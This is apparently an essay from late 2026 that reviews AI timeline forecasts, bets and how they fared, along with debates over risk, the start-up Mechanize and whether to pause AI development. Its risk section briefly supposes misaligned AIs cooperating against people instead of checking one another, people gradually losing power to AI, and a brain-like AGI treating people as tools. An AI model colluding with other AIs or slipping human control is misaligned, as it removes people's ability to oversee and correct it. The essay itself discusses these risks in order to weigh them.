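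The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n numbers. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that needed very slightly fewer steps, both for this and for multiplying large integers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. According to a note by David Harvey, experts widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication. In late November OpenAI found that the minimum for the Fourier transform in the standard theoretical model is about n√(log n) operations. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* reports that Lean has checked this proof too. For a million numbers, the count falls from roughly 20 million to 4.5 million, ignoring constant factors. It is less clear how much OpenAI's staff steered the work.

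A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote, in a passage Aaronson quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

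The last case is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, because the people with most reason to claim credit gave it to the AI. It also reverses the division of labour that the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted in June, in which people would keep the creative parts while AI did most of the technical grunt work (Willison 2026).

All three results answer questions that people had already asked. They go well beyond problems close to the training data, and the multiplication algorithm contradicted what most experts believed. They may also contain new concepts, as Galois's work did, but mathematicians will need time to study the proofs before they can tell.

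### Questions that nobody has asked

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Toby Ord argued that people would still do the deepest mathematics even if proof were completely automated. Computers had already taken over numerical calculation and then much of algebra. Ord expected proof to follow, but he ranked asking good questions and opening new fields above it.

A machine that proves theorems needs someone to choose which ones to prove. More possible statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that settled one every microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions without examining most of the others. Ord knew of no good test of this skill, and without one, developers have no clear reward for training it.

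Ord tried to measure how much of the information in a discovery is in the question. If a conjecture contains 100 bits of information, finding out whether it is true adds at most one more. But if the task is to find a proof, the same method puts nearly all the information in the proof, since even a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be vastly longer than the hypothesis. Neither count measures difficulty, because much of a long proof can be routine, and it can take centuries to think of a short question.

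The history of mathematics supports Ord better. Someone could have explained curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but people took another 2,000 years to think of it. None of the autumn results shows AI opening a field like that. But Ord wrote before those results and said only that there was very little evidence either way. He also said that AI might acquire these skills quickly.

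Patel had once wondered why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields. He accepted much of Ord's point about mathematics but thought it mattered less for AI research.

### How Wyeth changed position

Wyeth revised the original claim in stages. In about September 2025, Wyeth wrote that a model could refute it by proving a conjecture that interested mathematicians. GPT-5 had just helped Aaronson with a key step in a proof, though it was wrong at first and Aaronson corrected it over half an hour. Wyeth thought this might be the last time the claim was defensible. Aaronson then reported that the step "should have been obvious" and that a person had found a better one, which left Wyeth less impressed.

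When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in learning theory without help, Wyeth thought it might be the first result to meet the standard. In another post, less than a year after the original essay, Wyeth admitted underestimating reasoning models and wondered whether optimism had distorted the earlier forecast. Wyeth still saw no very convincing original insights, and acknowledged that the change of mind might have gone too far.

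After Claude Opus 4.6 did surprisingly well on METR's time-horizon test, Wyeth conceded a bet to Kokotajlo and wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not. Wyeth added that the test was not the main reason for the change, and promised to write more about it soon. AI had not yet produced the autumn proofs, so they played no part in the change.

### Which predictions failed

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
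|---|---|
| Wyeth: language models cannot do new research | Failed |
| Ruthenis: models up to GPT-6 will bring only minor improvements | Failed |
| Ruthenis: reports of AI discoveries will prove misleading | Failed in mathematics |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning will help mainly where answers are easy to check | Partly holds |
| Ruthenis: language models will not lead to AGI | Unsettled, but weaker |
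| Benson-Tilsen: under 4% chance of AGI by 2030 from the leading companies' work | Unsettled, and now looks too low |

Ruthenis had a stronger case about practical consequences. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model, run very cheaply, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. In August, METR wrote in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that it would have expected such a method to speed up progress in general, but had not seen this happen. One possible explanation was that people had spent far more on AI in some fields than in others. METR later assessed Anthropic and found a large acceleration in AI research, so the puzzle now applies mainly to other fields.

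It is debatable whether AI has "solved" mathematics in Ruthenis's sense, because the essay did not define the word. By Ord's standard, it has not. But AI has come close enough that the remaining predictions need a new defence. Using the exception would not be an excuse, because Ruthenis wrote it in advance.

Ruthenis drew a version of the distinction between proofs and concepts in March 2025, so it isn't an excuse invented after the autumn results. Someone replying to Wyeth that year also argued that models might learn to prove conjectures without learning to invent concepts. Wyeth did tighten the standard slightly, from any open conjecture to one that interested mathematicians, but the autumn results meet both versions. Wyeth's original complaint was partly that models hadn't proved any important theorems, so saying now that proofs never counted would reinterpret it.

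Benson-Tilsen's claim is the hardest to test. It is hard to tell from a finished proof whether the system that produced it formed its own concepts. Benson-Tilsen also did not count most of what AI companies do as research that leads to AGI, so the argument would stand even if the companies doubled their pace. A better test would be whether mathematicians start building theories on concepts that first appeared in a model's work.

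## Bets and forecasts checked against events

Wyeth and Ruthenis mostly made their predictions in words, so it is hard to tell how confident they were in the ones that turned out to be wrong. Other people in the debate staked money or published percentages, so both camps can be scored the same way, by how likely each thought the actual outcome was.

A bet reveals less about someone's beliefs than a stated probability does. Risking $1 to win $3 is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 25%, so taking the bet shows only that the person thinks their chance is higher than that.

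### The 2022 bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by listing seven achievements and offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. The table gives the conditions and Barnett's later assessment of each.

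| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily meet it within 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight |
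| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person | Still thought they were right |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

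Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded them in December, long before either deadline. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet, but he was sure enough that he would lose.

He blamed his error more on careless preparation than on surprising progress in AI. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and looked at the problems himself only after a model did unexpectedly well on them. Many were simple exercises. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the test look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model.

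The bet was a clear loss, but a poor test of whether AGI was near. Several readers pointed out that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet. The post gave a 30% chance of danger, but for the bet to be worth taking, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two of the conditions would be met by 2030. Barnett expected to lose when he made the bet, but he thought his chance of winning was better than 25%, which was enough at those odds.

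Barnett chose benchmarks because people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one might both accept them. He also thought there was "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy. The results so far fit that view quite well. More than three years after the offer, AI had met the conditions about benchmarks and mathematics, but not the ones about a dishwashing robot and a nearly faultless Tesla.

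Barnett's median for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his most likely year was around 2034. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records his 2025 forecast of growth above 5% a year by 2035–2040. That forecast was for a smaller change, so comparing the dates doesn't show how much further he had moved. Barnett also bet on an AI in a wager with Caplan, who argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Caplan agreed to test the AI on six of his economics exams by January 2029.

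### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022 Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and they staked no money on it.

Their wording left room for a dispute because Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that his early estimate of under 4% had been for Yudkowsky's version. He had doubled it after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal.

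The difference turned out not to matter in July 2025. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher's announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same rules as the contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Both companies announced their results within days of the contest.

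Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky deserves the better score. But he also thought it might well not happen, and 16% is closer to 8% than to a confident forecast of success. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained almost nothing, since he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it up to 84%. The result is also weak evidence about their main disagreement, how suddenly AI would take off.

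### Hanson's bet on GPT revenue

Hanson bet in 2020 that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) records that he lost. The question opened in August 2020, when OpenAI had just begun offering access to GPT-3. By the time it closed, its 362 forecasters gave Hanson a 0.1% chance of winning.

The question's title gives the threshold and the date but no odds, so the loss shows the direction of Hanson's error but not how confident he was. It is still stronger evidence than a benchmark result would be, because economics-minded dissenters usually prefer evidence from revenue, and customers had to decide that the product was worth paying for.

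### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

People with short timelines had also made checkable predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in their scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation allows a rough comparison between the pace of events and the pace in *AI 2027*. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI's reached that level in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

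The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave a pace of 58–66%, depending on the method. They summarised this as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse measure because it gives extra weight to categories with more predictions.

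Some of the multipliers depended on what the AI Futures Project compared reality with. METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve published alongside it. AI's contribution to research seemed to be growing slowly mainly because the project had started from too high a figure. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that when it wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a study suggesting that AI was helping programmers less than they believed. By late 2025, the project's estimate of how much AI was helping was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

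The grade partly supported the dissenters, since progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. The areas furthest behind included AI's help with AI research, on which the rest of the scenario depends. In the scenario, takeoff runs from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which puts takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

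The result supported Erdil much less. He then expected AI that could do all remote work around 2045. Getting there would take about 240 months, compared with at most 33 in the scenario, so progress would have to average about 14% of the scenario's pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also on schedule.

The gap then narrowed. A preliminary check in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. In November they took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI's effect on the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These later results don't make the earlier grade wrong, because a multiplier based on 2025 measures how fast AI was improving that year and can't be used to predict when AI research will begin to speed itself up.

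The November evidence also surprised the short-timeline camp, and other forecasters moved their dates earlier too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel's and Patel's revisions show how informed people interpreted the news, but a new forecast can't prove an old one wrong the way an event can. If several groups revise their dates because of the same assessment, they could all be making the same mistake.

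### Benchmarks moved before the economy did

Most forecasters outside both camps underestimated what AI would be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events. The superforecasters and the public did worst. Even Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, underestimated progress. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

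The largest error was about when AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median answer of about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

Company leaders, by contrast, tended to predict progress too early. Of the five forecasts that the AI Forecast Ledger has settled, it lists four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate can't be generalized to all forecasts. Todd judged leaders more leniently, by how late they were, and found that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. A forecast that missed its deadline can therefore still be more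 accurate than one that put the event decades away.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected too little revenue. It had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the companies went on to earn in 2025, but they overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified.

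Employment and total output had hardly changed, as most forecasters had expected. Dissenters who expect AI to spread slowly can fairly cite this, but it gives them little advantage over Todd, who also expected it while thinking AGI could be close.

### Predictions that are still open

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll took opposite sides of a bet about economic growth, along with three other people. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its members should put the chance above 20% and their opponents should put it lower.

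The bet's terms guard against misleading figures. Output per person has to rise 15% above its previous peak, so a full recovery from a 20% slump wouldn't count, even though output would grow by 25%. If official statistics included AI systems in the population, the bet would still count only people.

Even with careful terms, MacAskill could be right about AI and still lose the bet, because AI might surpass every human expert in 2031 while factories and power stations might take until 2035 to catch up. Judging by the dates they gave in 2025, Barnett and Erdil would both probably have taken Moll's side, even though they differed by 20 years on when growth would exceed 5%.

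Bets about catastrophe are harder still, because nobody could collect on them afterwards. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* covers the period to the end of 2027. In an earlier bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan got around the problem by paying first, and Yudkowsky must return the money plus winnings if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Survival until then would be only weak evidence about the risk in later years.

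Erdil has made two predictions that will come due much sooner. Patel reports that by 2027 he expects AI that can:

- beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games
- control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed

These are a big change from his conversation with Barnett, when he doubted that AI would master agency by 2030 and said that success at games without a guide would impress him most. But they need more precise terms. Steam sells many thousands of games, so a tester would have to decide which to try and how long to allow. The rules Barnett and Besiroglu set for their dishwashing robot would also work for laundry. They required an error rate below 1%, a time within 120% of a person's and no movements programmed in advance.

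Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive in 2027, so he, like Erdil, should expect AI to manage both tasks. If it does, that would not show that Erdil was right about timelines. Failure would count against both men, but more heavily against Kokotajlo, because Erdil could have been too hopeful about games and robots and still be right about 2040.

### How much one outcome can show

Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Either result would be compatible with both forecasts, so it would not settle who was right.

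The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift someone's opinion. It is the probability that one forecaster gave to the result, divided by the probability that the other gave it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer considers Kokotajlo and Erdil equally reliable, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50% against Erdil's 20%. If the explosion happens, the ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, and the observer should be 71% confident (2.5 ÷ 3.5) that his was the better forecast. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 in Erdil's favour, and the observer should be 62% confident that Erdil's was better.

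Someone who began by trusting Erdil five times as much would still trust him twice as much if the explosion happened. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and Erdil has said plainly that the explosion could happen.

The table compares this disagreement with two others. It lists Demski and Benson-Tilsen as forecasting the same event, although Benson-Tilsen's figure covered only the leading companies' work.

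| Event | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Ratio for the higher forecast if it happens | Ratio for the lower forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% | 2 | 1.1 |
| AI better than any expert before 2029 | Erdil, 20% | Kokotajlo, 50% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| AGI by 2030 | Benson-Tilsen, 4% | Demski, 60% | 15 | 2.4 |

In every row, the forecaster with the lower number loses more credit if the event happens than they gain if it doesn't. A long-timeline dissenter can therefore gain a little credit each year for being right, then lose most of it after a single event. The evidence from several small successes can be multiplied together only if the forecasts are independent. Most of these forecasts depend on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

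The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied for November 2026. A model that had given it a 40% chance would have become at least ten times more credible relative to the project's model. This helps explain why Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts so sharply.

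## What the dissenters conclude about risk, and how others answered

A forecast of when AI will overtake people doesn't settle how dangerous it will be. Suppose Alice thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of going catastrophically wrong. She then puts the chance of catastrophe by 2029 at 10%. Bob has a shorter timeline, with a 50% chance of arrival by 2029, but thinks it would have only a 10% chance of going catastrophically wrong. His estimate of the risk is therefore 5%, half of Alice's.

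Cotra told Robert Wiblin in an interview that how worried people are about AI is closely related to how much they think it will boost research. Byrnes fits that pattern, since he expects both enormous change and enormous danger. Erdil fits it badly, because he thinks explosive growth is plausible but worries much less than most people who share that view.

### Many AIs and gradual change

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett expect many AI systems to take over ordinary work step by step. In their 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett questioned the common assumption that AI must end in either utopia or extinction. When the three announced a company to automate work that April, they wrote that it could bring "vast abundance, much higher standards of living" and that they wanted this "as soon as possible".

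In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz reviewed Erdil and Besiroglu's long interview with Patel. He concluded that they expected controlling AI to be remarkably easy, and no harder if AI developed faster. They also seemed to him happy to let AIs control nearly all the world's resources. This is an opponent's summary, but the two sides do differ in values as well as forecasts, because many people worried about AI would consider AI control of those resources to be the disaster they fear.

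Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that gradual change can be dangerous too. He was concerned about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI replaces them. Citizens now have some power over governments because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI replaced them in all these roles, they could lose this power even if no AI attacked them. Kulveit thought that automating the economy without a solution to this problem was as unwise as building superintelligence without a plan for aligning it.

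Having many AIs may also help less than it seems. Arvind Narayanan expects people to use increasingly strong AI to build defences against the next, stronger systems. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a critic replied that if AIs are misaligned in similar ways, they might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both that defence would win and that, if he was wrong, a clear warning would come before it was too late.

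### Descendants or strangers

Hanson accepts that AIs may one day run the world, but he doesn't consider that a catastrophe in itself. He thinks of them as humanity's descendants, who would inherit much of its culture. Biological descendants would also drift from their ancestors' values, and people rarely call that extinction.

The comparison fits brain emulations best, since each would begin as a copy of a particular person. It is weaker for other kinds of AI, because developers have to produce an AI's motives by training, whereas parents can count on most children being born with roughly human instincts. Hanson's view also leaves largely open what happens to the people alive at the time, which depends on whether the AIs respect their property and lives.

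Byrnes worries most that a brain-like AGI might lack human social instincts. He thinks concern for other people comes from innate drives in the brain's steering system, and nobody knows how to write the equivalent in software. He expects a brain-like AGI without such drives to pursue its goals ruthlessly and treat people as either useful or in the way. He is therefore trying to work out how human social instincts work, so that developers could build something similar into an AGI before they turn it on.

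This bears on a disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Patel reports that one of the main questions in their November 2026 conversation was how well people should expect far more numerous and capable AIs to treat them, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice. On Byrnes's theory it matters very little, because language models learned to sound considerate by imitating considerate people, and an AI that learned mainly from rewards would have no such examples to copy. If language models become superhuman, their present behaviour is better evidence of how they would treat people, although further training could still change it.

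Byrnes expects advanced AI later than Kokotajlo does but has no less reason for alarm. He expects less warning than Erdil does, and he thinks the system will have fewer human habits than current ones.

### Mechanize

The sharpest dispute over what the dissenters' views justify began in April 2025, when Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett founded Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data "that will enable the full automation of the economy". AI would practise using a computer, coordinating with others and carrying out long tasks with no clear measure of success.

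The founders expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, so they put the potential market at the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Their investors included Patel and Jeff Dean of Google.

Many people who had valued the founders' research at Epoch AI were dismayed. Anthony Aguirre expressed "huge respect" for that work but called the company another entrant in the race to AGI. Adam Scholl considered its aim one of the most harmful anyone could pursue. Richard Ngo found it especially jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that expertise to speed AI up. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor", and that another critic saw the move as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding into AI development.

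Besiroglu denied that Mechanize's founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, agreed, saying they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Oliver Habryka replied that safety priorities had been clear in what they wrote online, and quoted a comment from three months earlier in which Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he took AI risks seriously. Sevilla did not found Mechanize, so his comment is better evidence about Epoch than about the founders. Epoch did not immediately comment to Fortune on the criticism.

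Besiroglu also defended the company's aim, arguing that automation would raise wages because people would become more valuable in jobs that AI couldn't do. That could be true for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to automate every job. Even if wages fell, he said, people would have other income, such as rents, dividends and government welfare. But many people own little that pays rent or dividends, so they would depend on governments that no longer needed their work, which was Kulveit's worry.

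Not everyone concerned about AI objected to the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed it as a step towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Ngo replied that an AI able to handle long, vague projects and work with others would be one of the least specialised products he had heard a company pitch.

Mowshowitz thought the risk of automating office work depended mainly on when superintelligence would arrive. If it was 20 years away, as the founders believed, the automation could make life better without bringing much danger closer. If it was near, the training data for that automation would leave people less time to prepare. The founders' forecasts were a weak basis for that choice. In the launch interview, they said AI was "very far" from being able to play a newly released game from Steam. Nineteen months later, Erdil expected AI to beat any game on Steam by 2027.

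Mechanize's first big success also came from programming. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described talks for Google to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. Mechanize's website listed software engineering as its current focus and automating other work as a long-term goal. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) presented the deal as a possible shortcut to the better coding AI Google wanted.

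Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) ("Google completes its talent acquisition of the start-up Mechanize"). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly followed. Erdil was working there by November. Mechanize, which investors had valued at $500 million earlier in the year, kept operating under a new chief executive.

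The outcome supports the critics on one point, because a company founded on the value of ordinary jobs ended up helping one of the leading AI developers catch up with its rivals. It did so through programming, the skill that AI companies most need to automate their own research. Programming is also ordinary work, however, and may simply have been the easiest place to start.

### Whether to pause

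On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* compared people's future role to that of a board of directors at a company staffed entirely by AIs. The board would depend on the AIs' explanations while everything happened faster and faster. By late November he thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be automated in 2027. He told Patel that people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

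Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel used a line from their discussion as the episode's subtitle: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A reasonable argument for this view is that a pause would need support from governments and voters for years. If they agreed to one before AI had visibly changed their lives, and nothing alarming followed, they might abandon it and be harder to persuade the next time. This is a bigger worry on Erdil's forecast of an 80% chance of no intelligence explosion before 2029.

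The same forecast also implies that waiting is risky. A 20% chance spread over about two years means that each year spent waiting for people to understand carries roughly a 10% chance that the explosion comes first. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the AIs would then do. Erdil can tolerate more delay than Kokotajlo because he considers the explosion less likely and, probably, less dangerous.

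Other people wanted a pause soon. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argued that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. Grace also saw little risk that people would forget to restart something so valuable. This is a good answer to people who mainly fear losing the benefits of AI, but a weaker one to those who fear that an early pause would collapse and protect no one.

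Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, set out a plan on behalf of Kokotajlo's group:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If China is determined to race regardless, resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

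The post was a reply to Amodei, who had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China was much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would probably not be enough. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome might need a global treaty.

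Christiano proposed a narrower pause, telling Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China might steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could.

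What a pause should cover depends on which account of progress is right. Christiano's pause would directly interrupt a software-only singularity. If Erdil is right that progress depends mostly on more chips, governments could slow it by limiting new data centres, which are large, expensive and easy to see. Neither measure would do much about the AI that Byrnes fears. He thinks a human-level version might run on a single gaming chip, and the people who discover how to build it may not work at a leading company. A pause on language models might even send more researchers looking for an alternative.

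### Acting on an early date without believing in it

A common reply to the dissenters is that preparing for AI to arrive early should take priority, even if that is unlikely. Only work that people start now can help in that case, while a later arrival would leave more time and probably more people to prepare for it.

Suppose each hour of work helps either if AI arrives early or if it arrives late, but not both. If the chance of early arrival is p, an hour spent on the early case is better only if it would do at least (1 − p)/p times as much good there as an hour of slower work would do in the late case.

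| Chance of early arrival | How many times as much good the hour must do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 4% | 24 |

Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is in the second row of the table, where urgent work has to be four times as effective as slower work. That is easy to believe when so few people are ready. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. At that level, urgent work would have to be at least 24 times as effective, which helps explain why he thinks people have neglected slower plans. Urgency can also make an hour of work less effective, because two or three years may be too short for it to change anything.

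### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord responds that most people should stop trying to decide which camp is right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Someone who rejects every other view has to believe that the judgment of equally capable people is almost never better than their own, although it is about half the time. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to 100.

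The forecasters' record gives some support to this humility. In November 2023 Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo compared their timelines, and each differed from the next by roughly a factor of three. In a later conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil said some of his predictions from that time had been too conservative and that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. Ord thought an equal mixture of the three forecasts would be a decent starting point. When he wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later since 2023 and Erdil's had moved earlier.

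Ord warned officials against two mistakes. The first was to choose whichever credible date they preferred. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't erupt just because that outcome is also credible. The second was to wait for the uncertainty to go away. It probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only blunt and hurried responses will be left.

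He wanted governments, academics and civil society to do more about early arrival than its probability alone would suggest. But he thought people already working on AI risk might be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. This could lead them to neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students, building an organisation or writing a book.

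Toby Ord used writing a book as an example. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. The book therefore loses about 20% of its expected value, much less than the feeling of urgency suggests. After finishing *The Precipice*, he had assumed there was no time to write another book, but he came to think this was a mistake.

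The discount is much larger on a shorter timeline. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it, gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance of arriving during the next. A project that pays off in January 2033 would keep only 37% of its value, so it would have to be about 2.7 times as valuable as one that paid off immediately. Some slow projects easily exceed that. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Kokotajlo's timeline shortened during 2026, so anyone who shares it would now need a slow project to be even more valuable.

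Ord also accepted that each contribution to AI safety matters more now, because far fewer people work on it than probably will later. This is sometimes a stronger reason to favour immediate work than the chance that AI will arrive too soon for slower work to help. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for both reasons.

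Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. By 2035, the leading companies and the kind of AI could be different. China might have built its own strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan. Double-digit unemployment might make strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advised against compromising one's values to please whoever is in charge now, and against predictions that would discredit the people making them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

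### Whether early safety work is wasted

Hanson has argued for saving most of the effort until dangerous systems are closer, because people will then know much more about what needs fixing. That works if AI develops gradually and in public, as he expects. But if Byrnes is right, there might be two years or less between the first impressive system and superintelligence, so work on human social instincts would have to be mostly complete by the time that first system appears.

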